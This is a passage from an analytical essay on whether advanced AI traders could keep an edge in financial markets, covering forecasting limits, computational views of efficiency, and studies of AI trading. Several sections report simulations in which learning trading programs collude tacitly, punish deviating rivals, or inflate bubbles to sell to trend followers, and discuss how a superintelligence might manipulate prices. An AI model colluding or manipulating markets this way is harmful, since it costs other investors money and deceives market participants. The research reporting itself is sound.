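Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that trained people are near the limit of forecasting will look much stronger if AI forecasters level off near the accuracy of the best human forecasters while AI keeps improving at other things. If AI forecasters keep improving past that level, the claim is wrong, and similar claims about other human skills will look weaker too. In July, Astral Codex Ten predicted good evidence within a year and a decisive answer within two.

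A plateau could have other causes, though. AI systems and people read much the same news, so they may share a limit that new sources of information would remove. Some of the AI systems' current errors could clearly be reduced. De Neufville notes that they can't read some web pages that people can, and that they are sometimes overconfident. Alexander reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one. Better forecasters could correct errors that keep going in the same direction.

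To tell whether forecasting accuracy has reached a plateau, researchers would also have to compare forecasts with actual events rather than with market prices. As AI forecasters bet more money, prices will reflect more of their information. The forecasters' lead over the market could then stay close to zero for years while both became much more accurate.

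## Can more computation find what prices have missed?

Two forecasters can read the same news and draw different conclusions. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between having data and working out what they imply with the example of a computer whose program we know. If the program's output depends on a coin toss we haven't seen, no amount of thinking will tell us the answer. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, we can find the answer without new data by calculating for longer. Public information about a company may resemble the second case, in that everything a trader needs has been published but nobody has done the calculation.

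### Efficient for traders with short memories

*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) defines a market as efficient with respect to a given amount of computing time or memory if no strategy that uses only that much can make a profit.

In their model, the price of one asset follows a repeating pattern, and a trader bets each day on a rise or a fall based on the last few days' changes. Suppose the pattern of daily changes is −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2. A trader who remembers two days sees a fall followed by a rise three times per cycle. The next move is down twice and up once, so the trader does best to bet on a fall, and is wrong one day in seven. A trader who remembers five days is never wrong.

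Other patterns are undetectable to a trader with a shorter memory. Suppose that in every four-day cycle the price moves up or down at random for three days, then rises on the fourth if the number of falls was even and drops if it was odd. A trader who remembers only two days can't predict the next one better than chance. A trader who remembers three days and applies the rule every day is right on every fourth day and half the time on the others, or 62.5 percent of the time overall. Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that such a market exists for every length of memory. The pattern is artificial, but it shows how the same public prices can look random to one trader and predictable to another.

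Traders with short memories can also create profits for those with longer ones. Hasanhodzic and colleagues construct a market with two stretches that a long-memory trader can't tell apart at one point, so any bet there wins in one stretch and loses in the other. A short-memory trader can profit in only one of the stretches, and its orders slightly change the prices there. This change lets the long-memory trader tell them apart, which raises its score (right bets minus wrong ones) from 2 to 4 per cycle. If another long-memory trader had gone first, it would have changed both stretches in the same way, and the score would have stayed at 2.

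The traders in this example take turns and pay no trading costs, and the score doesn't depend on how far the price moves. The example therefore can't show how much money a more capable trader would make from weaker ones.

### Does market efficiency depend on P = NP?

Suppose you want to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, because it has only 44,850 pairs. Finding such a group is much harder, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group. Lance Fortnow uses this example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) to introduce the P versus NP problem.

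P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the set of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the two sets are the same.

Whether P = NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026. Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some solutions are much harder to find than to check. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to calculate certain formulas. It doesn't settle the original problem. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime. Another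 complexity theorist, Scott Aaronson, now feels that one "is not far", according to Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026).

*Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (Maymin, 2010) connects this problem to share prices. Maymin starts with a record of n days on which a share rose or fell. A trader could have bought, sold short or done nothing on each day, so there are 3ⁿ possible sequences of positions. That is about 10 billion for a month of 21 trading days, and a 121-digit number for a year of 252. A computer can test any one sequence in a single pass through the record, but it could not test all the sequences for a year.

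Maymin points out that this count is too large, since it includes the sequence that, in hindsight, was right every day. A real strategy has to follow a rule, so he considers rules for deciding whether to buy based on the last t days. For one share, the best rule is easy to find. The trader sorts the record by the pattern of the previous t days and buys after the patterns that usually came before a rise.

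The difficulty arises when a trader with a fixed budget chooses among many shares. Maymin treats this as a knapsack problem, in which a person fills a bag of limited size with items worth at least a certain amount. A share's price is its size, and its later profit is its value. The knapsack problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Maymin also assumes that traders look further back as the record gets longer. He concludes that if P ≠ NP, traders will fall ever further behind in testing strategies, and profitable patterns will remain in prices.

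The knapsack step doesn't support that conclusion. A problem is NP-complete because of its hardest cases, and traders may never face those. With 1,000 candidate shares and a budget of $1 million counted in whole dollars, a standard method finds the best choice in about a billion steps, which takes a computer a few seconds. The problem is also hard only because each item must be taken whole or not at all. A trader who can choose how much of each share to buy can rank them by expected profit per dollar and buy in that order.

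In reply to a similar objection, Maymin argues that approximate solutions are little help in finance, because a market isn't efficient if even 1 percent of strategies still work. That is a fair point about searching for patterns. But for the knapsack problem, fast methods can get within 1 percent of the highest possible profit, which leaves little for anyone else to find. Unlike the knapsack problem, many optimisation problems are hard to approximate closely. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, that for many such problems even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is NP-hard to find.

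To prove the converse, that efficient markets would imply P = NP, Maymin tries to make a market solve logic puzzles. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes an order to buy share A, buy share B or sell share C, and whichever trade happens first cancels the other two. When he wrote, exchanges didn't offer such orders across different shares. Even if they had, efficiency would only mean that prices reflect the available information. It wouldn't give anyone a reason to solve a hard puzzle to fill a few small orders.

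Maymin's evidence is also weak. He expects mispricing to grow as data accumulate. He notes that a momentum strategy's returns rose from −6.56 percent in 1927–1940 to 3.65 percent in 1941–1965 and 5.10 percent in 1965–1989, while the number of monthly price records grew from 125,000 to 1.75 million. Three periods are too few to establish a trend, and researchers had singled out momentum because it did well in the last of them.

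It is still plausible that the number of possible patterns grows faster than anyone's ability to test them. If so, a superintelligence couldn't find them all, but to have an edge it would only need to find some that other traders had missed. A proof that P = NP might not change this soon because, as Fortnow notes, the method it provided could be too slow to use.

*Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* (Maymin, 2026) extends the argument to companies that secretly agree to keep their prices high. Such an agreement lasts only if its members can tell cheating from a change in demand. Maymin shows that this is NP-hard in general, and concludes that markets can be informationally efficient or competitive, but not both. The proof assumes that no fast method does noticeably better than guessing in the cases a market actually produces, which he acknowledges is a stronger assumption than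 P ≠ NP. He argues that almost all possible markets meet this condition, but real ones may be exceptions if their demand is simple enough. His conclusion also depends on the 2010 argument.

### Prices that no fast strategy can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price is a probability. A trading strategy exploits the market if its losses are bounded but its profits can grow without limit. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time exploits them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such prices.

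Suppose that on day n the market opens trading in a share that pays $1 if digit number 2ⁿ of pi is a 7. No known method calculates such distant digits in polynomial time, so a fast trader can only observe that about one digit in ten is a 7. If these shares stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling them, in amounts small enough to limit the possible loss, and gain about 5 cents a share on average. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents. But a trader with time to calculate the digits before they became public could buy only the shares that will pay, at 10 cents each, and collect $1 for each. The criterion doesn't rule out such a trader, because it covers only polynomial-time strategies.

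Polynomial-time strategies include many that are far too slow for any real computer, so the criterion would also stop a superintelligence that used polynomial-time strategies from earning unlimited profits. But it doesn't cap profits at any particular amount, so a strategy could earn a trillion dollars before prices caught up. Garrabrant and colleagues say their results hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take, and they describe their algorithm as impractical.

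No real market has this guarantee, because its prices depend on who is trading. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (2025) argues that a market will be inefficient if its traders have limited information and limited models. Better models could then find what those traders missed, if the data contain enough evidence.

### When the data run out first

Ten days of rises and falls can form 1,024 patterns. If a trading rule assigns one of two actions, buying or selling, to each pattern, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. A trader with unlimited computing power could test them all. But under the strictest correction for testing so many rules, one with an annual return-to-risk ratio of 1 would need about 1,400 years of data to be distinguishable from rules that did well by luck.

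The economists Rui Da, Stefan Nagel and Dacheng Xiu call a related problem the statistical limit of arbitrage. When many shares are each slightly mispriced, traders who have to learn about the mispricing from past returns can't do as well as they could if they knew it exactly.

Suppose there are 1,000 shares whose risks are unrelated. Each one's return varies by 30 percentage points a year, and its average is too high or too low by a constant amount, typically 3 points. By the formula that Jensen and his colleagues apply to published strategies, a trader with ten years of returns should expect only 9/(9 + 90), or one eleventh, of a recorded surplus to continue. The best possible portfolio then has the following return-to-risk ratio, before costs:

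| What the trader knows | Return-to-risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Ten years of returns | 0.95 |
| Forty years of returns | 1.7 |
| A hundred years of returns | 2.2 |
| The direction of each mispricing, but not its size | 2.5 |
| The exact size of each mispricing | 3.2 |

No amount of computing can raise the ratio above 0.95 if the only data are ten years of returns. More frequent prices wouldn't help, because a share's average growth over ten years depends only on its first and last prices and its dividends. This counts against Maymin's suggestion that finer data will keep adding profitable patterns.

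Evidence other than past returns can get around the limit. A trader who could tell from companies' accounts which shares were too cheap and which were too expensive would do better than one who had only a century of returns data. More computing could make that possible by extracting more information from public documents.

### What an upgrade is worth once others have it

An advantage in analysing public documents may shrink as other traders get similar tools. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, models a market where everyone has the same public record of past prices, payouts and economic data, but some investors have algorithms that extract more from it. Each investor also has a private clue about the asset. A real example would be learning of strong orders by visiting a supplier. The benefit of a better algorithm is

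value of extra computation = (1/γ) × I(payoff; M | p, s, F)

Here γ is the investor's risk aversion, M is the additional public history that the better algorithm can process, p is the price, s is the private clue, and F is what the ordinary algorithm already extracts. I is mutual information, the same measure as in Barron and Cover's bound. The formula counts only what M adds about the payoff for someone who already knows p, s and F. When everything follows bell curves, it becomes

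(1/2γ) × ln(variance of the payoff without the upgrade / variance with it)

where each variance is the uncertainty that remains after the investor has used all the available information. Grossman and Stiglitz's formula for the value of research has the same form.

In one of Shimao's illustrations, γ is 1 and the upgrade reduces the remaining variance from 0.60 to 0.43, which makes it worth 0.163. If other investors' trades then put more of this analysis into the price, the variance without the upgrade falls to 0.53. If prices also reveal less private news, the variance with the upgrade rises to 0.475. After both changes, the upgrade is worth only 0.053. No algorithm can remove the 0.1 of the variance that is pure chance, so even one that removed all the rest would have been worth about 0.9 at the start.

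Shimao then calculated how a market would behave as advanced AI spread. The value of an upgrade fell by 56 percent, from 0.0233 to 0.0102 in the model's monetary units. In a separate experiment, where neural networks learned from market data and traded with each other, it fell by 44 percent, from 0.0213 to 0.0119.

The spread of AI also made prices reveal less about private discoveries. An investor whose algorithm can already infer strong sales from published reports will revise the forecast less after visiting the supplier, and so will trade less on the visit. Better forecasts also reduce risk, which encourages larger positions. But Shimao proves that investors still respond less to their clues when a better algorithm first arrives, if the clues and the payoff depend on the same underlying condition.

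In a numerical model of a market, prices revealed private news with a precision of 2.47 before investors used advanced AI. That precision fell to 2.26 when they first used it and to 2.07 after they retrained their algorithms on the new prices, a total loss of about 16 percent. In one example, much of the further loss after retraining came from investors who had not upgraded, because their old algorithms had learned from prices that other investors' AI had changed.

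As AI spread in the calculated market, prices became more useful to observers who couldn't do the analysis themselves. An observer with limited computing power learned about 36 percent more from the price, while the price added about 13 percent less to what an advanced observer already knew.

These results depend on strong assumptions. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, investors have constant absolute risk aversion and are price takers, and the supply of the asset varies at random. The asset pays out once and then expires, so nobody needs to predict its resale price. The formula also requires normal distributions and correct forecasts. Shimao sets the share of investors who upgrade instead of letting each investor decide whether to, and the value of an upgrade excludes its cost.

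In the calculated market, an upgrade became less valuable as others adopted AI. Shimao tried 180 combinations of parameters, and the value fell in all 147 for which the calculation reached an equilibrium. In principle, the value could rise instead, for example if the adopters' trading left investors with ordinary algorithms more uncertain. The neural experiment is weaker evidence, because its results average three training runs, and the networks kept changing when Shimao retrained them on fresh data.

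Shimao also looked for this mechanism outside the model. Across 58,807 quarterly earnings reports from American companies, current market data reduced a simple model's forecasting errors by 0.60 percent and a richer model's by 0.14 percent. In 50 further cases, Shimao gave two language models a hypothetical private estimate of a company's earnings. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecast about 6 percent less than the older GPT-5.2 did. Both findings fit the idea that better analysis of public data leaves less to learn from other sources, but neither measures trading profits.

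In Shimao's model, an upgrade loses value because rivals trade on similar analysis. A superintelligence that found patterns no rival could find would avoid that competition. The formula can't show how much it would earn, though, because the value grows without limit as γ approaches zero. An investor who barely minds risk would take enormous positions, and the model assumes that these don't move the price. Kyle's model, in which large orders move the price, is a better guide for a single very large trader.

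### Could computers make prices perfect?

In *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?* (2015), the economist Robert Shiller considered a future in which computers price every asset correctly and nobody can beat the market. He thought the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox would be less of an obstacle if computers made all the decisions, because even a tiny edge could pay for running them. This fits the 1980 formula, in which the share of information missing from prices shrinks as research gets cheaper but reaches zero only if research is free.

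Shiller still called the financial singularity illusory. He argued that stories, some of them crazy, drive markets, and that even investors who don't believe the stories have to reckon with those who do. As evidence, he pointed to the 2015 plunge in Chinese share prices, when news reports described crowds trading on hunches and superstition. That was a good reason to think markets were far from perfect then, but it is weak evidence about a market where AI does nearly all the trading.

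Shimao's distinction between analysis and discovery would still be a reason for doubt in such a market. Even if traders analyze the public record perfectly, the price won't reflect a supplier's unpublished orders until someone finds out about them and trades.

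## What happens when AI traders face each other?

Better analysis lost value in Shimao's model because rivals traded on similar analysis. Many limits on an edge also depend on rivals competing the profit away. If AI systems do most of the trading, those rivals will be AI systems too. They might copy each other until none of them earns anything, or they might trade less aggressively and share the profit a single trader would have made.

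### AI traders that see only the price

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) models humans and AI systems that repeatedly trade an asset of uncertain value. Each human gets a private clue, the true value plus an error. Naive humans trade only on their clue, while sophisticated ones also use the price. The AI traders get no clue. They use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries others. Here an action is a rule for how much to buy or sell at each price.

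The AI traders start with different rules but learn from the same prices, and the researchers prove that they converge on one strategy. This strategy is the best one for someone who knows only how prices relate to values, so the AI traders end up like the traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model who don't pay for research. The proof assumes that each AI trader is too small to move the price.

Holding x units costs a trader γx²/2, so the best position is (forecast − price)/γ. Substituting that into the trader's profit gives

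average profit = (mean squared error of the price − mean squared error of the forecast) / 2γ

A trader therefore makes money only if the forecast is more accurate than the price, and the trader with the most accurate forecast earns the most. In one of the researchers' examples, 30 percent of these traders are naive humans, 30 percent are sophisticated humans and 40 percent are AI. If the sophisticated humans are fully rational, solving the model gives the following results, in units where the asset's value has a standard deviation of 1 and γ is 1:

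| Trader | Forecast uses | Mean squared error | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive human | Clue | 0.500 | −0.043 |
| AI | Price | 0.4142 | 0.0001 |
| Sophisticated human | Clue and price | 0.293 | 0.061 |

The price's own error is 0.4144, so the AI traders barely improve on it. They do better than naive humans only when there is little noise trading and the clues are moderately accurate. Very good clues are more accurate than the price, and very poor ones leave the price with too little information for the AI to learn from.

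The most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI traders because they know everything the AI traders know and also receive a clue that the AI traders lack. That result depends entirely on the assumption that the AI traders receive no clue. By the same formula, one small AI trader with a clue as good as the humans' would earn the same 0.061. If its clue had half the error variance of theirs, it would earn 0.094, about 50% more. The theorem is a sound limit on systems that learn only from prices, but not on systems that read company accounts, count ships or phone suppliers.

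### How copies crowd each other out

The researchers also prove that profit per AI trader falls to zero as the number of AI traders grows. With fully rational sophisticated humans, the model's equations show how fast:

profit per AI trader ∝ 1 / (number of humans + number of AI traders)²

When there are as many AI traders as humans, each AI trader earns a quarter of what the first one earned. With nine AI traders for every human, each earns a hundredth. The AI traders' combined profit is highest when the two groups are equal in size, and at nine to one it is 36 percent of that maximum.

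Crowding therefore hurts separate owners more than it would a single owner. Independent firms will keep adding AI traders as long as each new one covers its costs, even though each addition lowers everyone else's profit. A firm that owned all the AI traders would stop adding them once there were as many as human traders, and would leave part of the mispricing uncorrected.

### Holding back without an agreement

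Rival firms could get the same benefit if each traded less. Suppose two traders know that a $10 share is worth $12, and the price rises by $1 for every 100,000 shares they buy.

| Behaviour | Orders | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 66,667 each | $11.33 | $44,400 each |
| Both hold back | 50,000 each | $11.00 | $50,000 each |
| One cheats | 75,000 and 50,000 | $11.25 | $56,250 and $37,500 |

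Holding back raises their profits by 12.5 percent, but each could do better by cheating. Collusion normally needs some way to make cheating unprofitable.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such a market with Q-learning programs that knew the asset's value. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate, yet they earned more than they would have by competing. The researchers found two reasons for this.

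The first is punishment, which appears when there is little noise trading and many investors respond to the price without following news about value. The last price then shows fairly clearly how aggressively everyone traded. At first the programs trade aggressively, which is profitable against rivals that are still acting at random. Once they all do it, profits fall. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that trading cautiously is profitable after a moderate price move. After a large move, trading aggressively is still the most profitable choice, so a program that abandons caution sets off a round of aggressive trading that lowers profits for all of them.

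To test this, the researchers added unexpected orders to the market. A shock of 0.25 percent of a program's usual order had no effect on the programs' later trading. Shocks of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent each led to a similar burst of aggressive trading that lasted about two periods. In this market, the two programs earned about 10 percent more than competitors would. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that punishment had sustained it.

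The second reason is a learning mistake, which becomes the main cause when noise trading is heavy or few investors of that kind are present. Suppose a program places a large order just as noise traders are buying too. The price jumps, the program loses money, and it lowers its estimate of large orders so much that it stops placing them. If luck instead makes a large order look too good, the program keeps placing it and soon corrects the estimate. Only the underestimates last, so all the programs become too cautious. When the researchers forced one program to trade more, it earned more and the other didn't respond. They call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

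In both cases, prices contain less information and the market becomes less liquid. In the two-trader example, the price stops at $11 instead of $11.33. Collusion generally weakened as the number of programs rose from two to nine.

Even if they collude perfectly, a group of traders with the same information can't earn more together than one trader acting for all of them. That limit could be higher if traders can create mispricing as well as exploit it. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes simulated programs that plan ahead and learn to inflate bubbles together, then sell to investors who follow trends.

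### Would this happen in a real market?

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. This distinction matters legally, but it does not change the extra profit.

A more serious objection is that the programs learned very slowly. In slides discussing the research, Hao Yang (2025) asked whether traders train for so long, whether market conditions would stay the same and whether there would be enough data. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision a second during New York trading hours, that would take between three and a half years and about 8,500 years.

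Dou and colleagues answer that firms often train such programs in simulated markets before using them. That would solve the problem of time, but each simulator relies on one firm's guess about its rivals. Programs trained in separate simulators might learn habits that are incompatible when they trade with each other.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether trading programs punish a rival for cheating. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to deviate for a single period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. In Kyle's market with ordinary noise, Q-learning programs traded so cautiously that they had moved 86 percent of the way from competition to a cartel. But the rival never reacted to cheating, which was profitable. The caution disappeared when the programs also updated their estimates for orders they hadn't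 placed. A superintelligence could presumably work out what an untried order would have earned, so it shouldn't trade too cautiously for this reason.

More capable traders may find punishment easier. In the 2025 simulations, programs that remembered more of the market's history colluded more successfully through punishment. But the language models that Tran and Yu only prompted to trade, including GPT-5.5, earned no more than competing traders would, and none punished a rival unless told to. A small language model reached cartel-level profits after training against copies of itself, but it had only learned to order exactly the number shown as the asset's value, which it also did when it traded alone.

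Experiments with shop prices suggest that some differences between AI rivals weaken collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient copies of a language model set prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The figure rose to 36 percent with three copies, then fell to 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. A language model paired with a Q-learning program raised prices by only 2 to 8 percent. Unequal ability didn't have this effect. A larger and a smaller model together still reached 21 percent, with the larger one leading.

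Using different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that mixed groups of AI sellers were sometimes at least as prone to collude as groups running one model. Collusion is probably harder in financial markets, because traders must infer each other's orders from noisy data, whereas sellers who set prices can see each other's prices.

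### Can AI traders infer what the others know?

Even AI traders that compete as hard as they can may miss profits if they misread each other's trades. Galanis (2026) tested this in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, using prediction markets with three AI traders. Each trader received part of the information about a yes-or-no question, and together they had enough to answer it. A contract paid $1 if the answer was yes, and an automatic market maker always offered to trade and moved the price after each order.

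The first experiment, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets and eight language models. In the two easier of its four versions, the median price of the correct answer was almost $1. In the third it was 73 cents, and in the hardest it was 50 cents, no better than a guess. The hardest version resembled a puzzle in which people can see whether others' faces are dirty but not their own, so each has to work out what the others' actions reveal. In theory, rational traders should have reached the right price in all four.

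In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where fewer markets were confidently wrong but more stayed near 50 cents. Letting traders post messages or trade for more rounds made no significant difference in the main experiment. A second set of 1,728 markets, in which traders first received a summary of earlier results, also showed no improvement.

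A trader that could solve the hardest version of the puzzle could buy a contract certain to pay $1 for about 50 cents, at least until its own orders moved the price. Galanis also found that an AI trader's profit rose with its score on a general intelligence index and fell as the average score in its market rose. This fits the idea that an edge depends on being better than rivals. However, the markets were tiny, and newer models may solve the puzzle.

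Learning by trial and error can also leave profits for others. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, simulated AI traders in a market based on ten American shares. They designed the market to rule out collusion, but the AI traders still fell short of rational trading when many learned at once. Each trader's experiments moved prices and made it harder for the others to learn from their own results. Returns therefore stayed more predictable than they would have been among rational traders. A trader that already understood the market could have profited from the remaining patterns.

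### How quickly would AI rivals remove an edge?

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, offer a formula for the time it takes a trading signal to lose half its strength:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the signal's natural rate of decay and δ is the extra decay caused by AI trading. With θ at 0.012 a month, the half-life without AI is about 58 months. The paper's headline half-life of 18 months requires δ to be about 0.027 a month. Meng and Chen chose the values that produce this rate rather than measuring it, and their empirical section uses simulated portfolios and fund returns. The formula proves only that signals fade sooner if AI trading adds to the rate of decay.

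The formula for δ also has a flaw. It multiplies the number of AI traders by ρ, a measure of how much of their error they share, so in the formula AI traders don't speed up the decay if ρ is zero. But traders with unrelated errors would still buy the same underpriced share, and their errors would largely cancel out, so they should correct the price especially well.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) separates the two effects. In its model, one part of AI traders' combined orders pushes the price towards the asset's value, and another comes from their shared error, which doesn't average out however many traders there are. Suppose 100 AI traders each misjudge a share's value by about $1. If their errors are unrelated, their average forecast is off by about 10 cents. If they share half of the error variance, the average is off by about 71 cents, and adding more traders hardly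 reduces the error.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and that a market that copes well with random mistakes may not cope with correlated ones. Similar AI traders would therefore compete away the profit from whatever they all notice, especially if new firms can enter freely, but leave a larger profit for anyone who notices what they all miss.

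Current evidence doesn't show which effect is stronger. In May, Lee (2026) reported in *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing* that AI models were doing badly in public trading experiments. Galanis cites Sheng and co-authors, who found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2 to 4 percent a year more than other funds, after adjusting for risk. The difference may exist because better-run funds adopted AI first. If AI did cause it, competition hadn't yet removed it.

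A superintelligence would gain most from rivals that shared mistakes it didn't make. It would gain much less if it competed with several equally capable systems, unless they learned to limit their orders. If no other system were as capable, it could limit its own orders and keep the whole profit without needing others to cooperate.

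## When do the limits on an edge stop applying?

A trader that limits its own orders still has to wait for other people's mistakes. The limits described so far assume that the trader bets on outcomes it doesn't control, that its orders move the price and so reveal part of what it knows, that rivals can enter the market and copy it, and that the rules stay the same while it trades. A very capable participant could look for situations where one of these assumptions is false, and its edge there would last as long as it gained advantages faster than others adapted.

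### Betting on your own invention

Someone who decides an outcome doesn't need to predict it, so limits on prediction, such as the unpredictability of a fair coin toss, don't apply to them. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is learning early what everyone will learn eventually, such as next year's weather. Discovery is finding something that would stay hidden if nobody looked for it, such as a way to make a new alloy.

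In his numerical example, everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 or 80 next year, depending on the harvest. People can trade claims that each pay one unit next year if a particular harvest comes. A claim on the large harvest costs 0.3 units of today's corn and a claim on the small one costs 0.5, so each person's corn and claims are worth 200 units in total. Someone who secretly learns that the harvest will be large can exchange everything for 667 claims on it and then announce the news. The price of those claims rises to 0.5, which raises that person's wealth from 200 to 333. No extra corn has grown, so the whole gain comes from other people.

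Kyle's insider tries to hide what a share is worth, but this speculator wants everyone to know about the harvest as soon as the trades are done. An inventor can likewise trade on a discovery before publicizing it, and can also choose when to announce it. Hirshleifer's example is Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, largely without success, to stop people copying it. The gin would affect the prices of cotton, the land that grew it and the enslaved people forced to work there, as well as the business of warehouses, shippers and wool producers. Whitney knew about it before anyone else and could have bet on those changes, but apparently didn't.

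Profits from such bets can be much larger or smaller than the value of the invention. Hirshleifer points out that a minor improvement in locomotives might lead a railway to choose a different route, which would make some landowners rich and ruin others.

Suppose an AI company develops a battery that needs no lithium, and lithium producers' shares will lose half their value when it announces the battery. About $1 billion of those shares change hands each day, with a daily volatility of 2 percent. For 60 days, the company sells borrowed shares equal to a tenth of the daily volume, or $6 billion in total. If the square-root law holds for a sale that long, which nobody has established, price impact lowers the company's average sale price by about 3 percent, and the company gains about $2.8 billion before the cost of buying the shares back. A trader with perfect daily forecasts of an equally active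 share would need more than 17 years to earn as much.

Hirshleifer lists several reasons why an inventor may earn far less. The inventor may have little money to bet and may find it hard to sell the secret instead, because anyone can claim to have valuable knowledge. There may also be no way to bet on the invention alone. Whitney couldn't be sure that cotton would get cheaper, since many other things affected its price. If an invention lowers a price by 10 percent on average, but other causes typically move it by 30 percent in either direction, someone who bets on a fall will lose more than a third of the time.

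Each invention pays this way only once, because prices adjust when the news comes out. Rivals can end the opportunity sooner by inventing the same thing. The edge lasts only if the inventor keeps being the first to make discoveries that move prices.

### Moving a price on purpose

Some traders try to influence prices dishonestly by taking actions that change what a company is worth or by spreading false information, both of which are generally illegal in the United States. They may also try to manipulate a price just by trading. This looks as if it shouldn't work, because buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it back down, so the trader tends to buy high and sell low. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, call this the unravelling problem.

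Allen and Gale (1992) proved that unravelling doesn't always protect a market. A trader who knows nothing about a share can still profit if other investors think the trader might be informed. They can't tell a bluff from a purchase based on good news, so the price may not fall all the way back.

Trading can change what a company is worth. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) models managers who treat the share price as evidence about whether an investment is a good idea. They can cancel a good project because of misleading trades, which makes the company worth less. Only a trader who bets on a fall can profit from misleading managers this way, because a bad decision lowers the company's value whether it invests too little or too much.

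A superintelligence with a record of being right would meet Allen and Gale's condition better than any other trader. But each bluff would weaken that reputation, and investors who suspected bluffing would react less to its trades. Regulators can respond too. Aggarwal and Wu found 142 manipulation cases in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's records for 1990 to 2001, mostly in small markets with little trading. This suggests that big markets are harder to manipulate, though the records cover only people the regulator pursued.

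In Aggarwal and Wu's model, adding traders who search for information can make manipulation more profitable, because they compete to buy whatever an informed person seems to be buying. Enforcement therefore matters most where many people are trying to learn from each other's trades.

### Mistakes that nobody can profit from correcting

Yudkowsky imagines a town called Boomville where 20,000 optimists compete for 10,000 houses, while 10,000 fund managers correctly expect prices to fall. If the houses were shares, the managers could borrow some and sell them until the price came down. Nobody can do that with a house, so the optimists keep outbidding each other and the price stays too high. A house priced far too low wouldn't stay that way, because any manager could buy it.

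He uses the example to separate relative efficiency from two other ideas, inexploitability and adequacy. A market is inexploitable for a person who can't find a strategy that reliably earns more than other participants do, even if some prices are predictably wrong. House prices in Boomville are inefficient relative to the fund managers, who can predict the fall, but the market is inexploitable for them. A system is adequate if people have already made the obvious cheap improvements. For example, medicine would be adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if doctors already used every measure known to save that many lives for that amount.

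Rules can also keep traders from correcting a wrong price. At one point in 2016, prices on the American betting site PredictIt implied a 60 percent chance that Hillary Clinton would become president, while prices on the international site Betfair implied 80 percent. Someone who bet on her at PredictIt and on Donald Trump at Betfair would have paid about 80 cents for an almost certain payout of $1. But PredictIt charged fees and limited bets to $850 per contract. After fees and taxes, Yudkowsky expected to make little more than $30 from betting on Clinton there. A trader who alone could get around the rules would have an edge, but changing them for everyone would let other bettors close the gap.

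An agent that can do more than trade may be able to profit where fund managers can't. In Boomville, that agent is a builder. Suppose houses there sell for $500,000 and will eventually fall to $300,000. A builder who can quickly finish a house for $350,000 makes $150,000 by selling it, even though it cost more to build than it will eventually be worth. Once the builder has added 10,000 houses, every optimist has one and the high price collapses. The total profit therefore can't exceed $1.5 billion, and it will be less if the price falls before then. Other builders will want to do the same, so the money goes to whoever can get land and planning permission and finish first.

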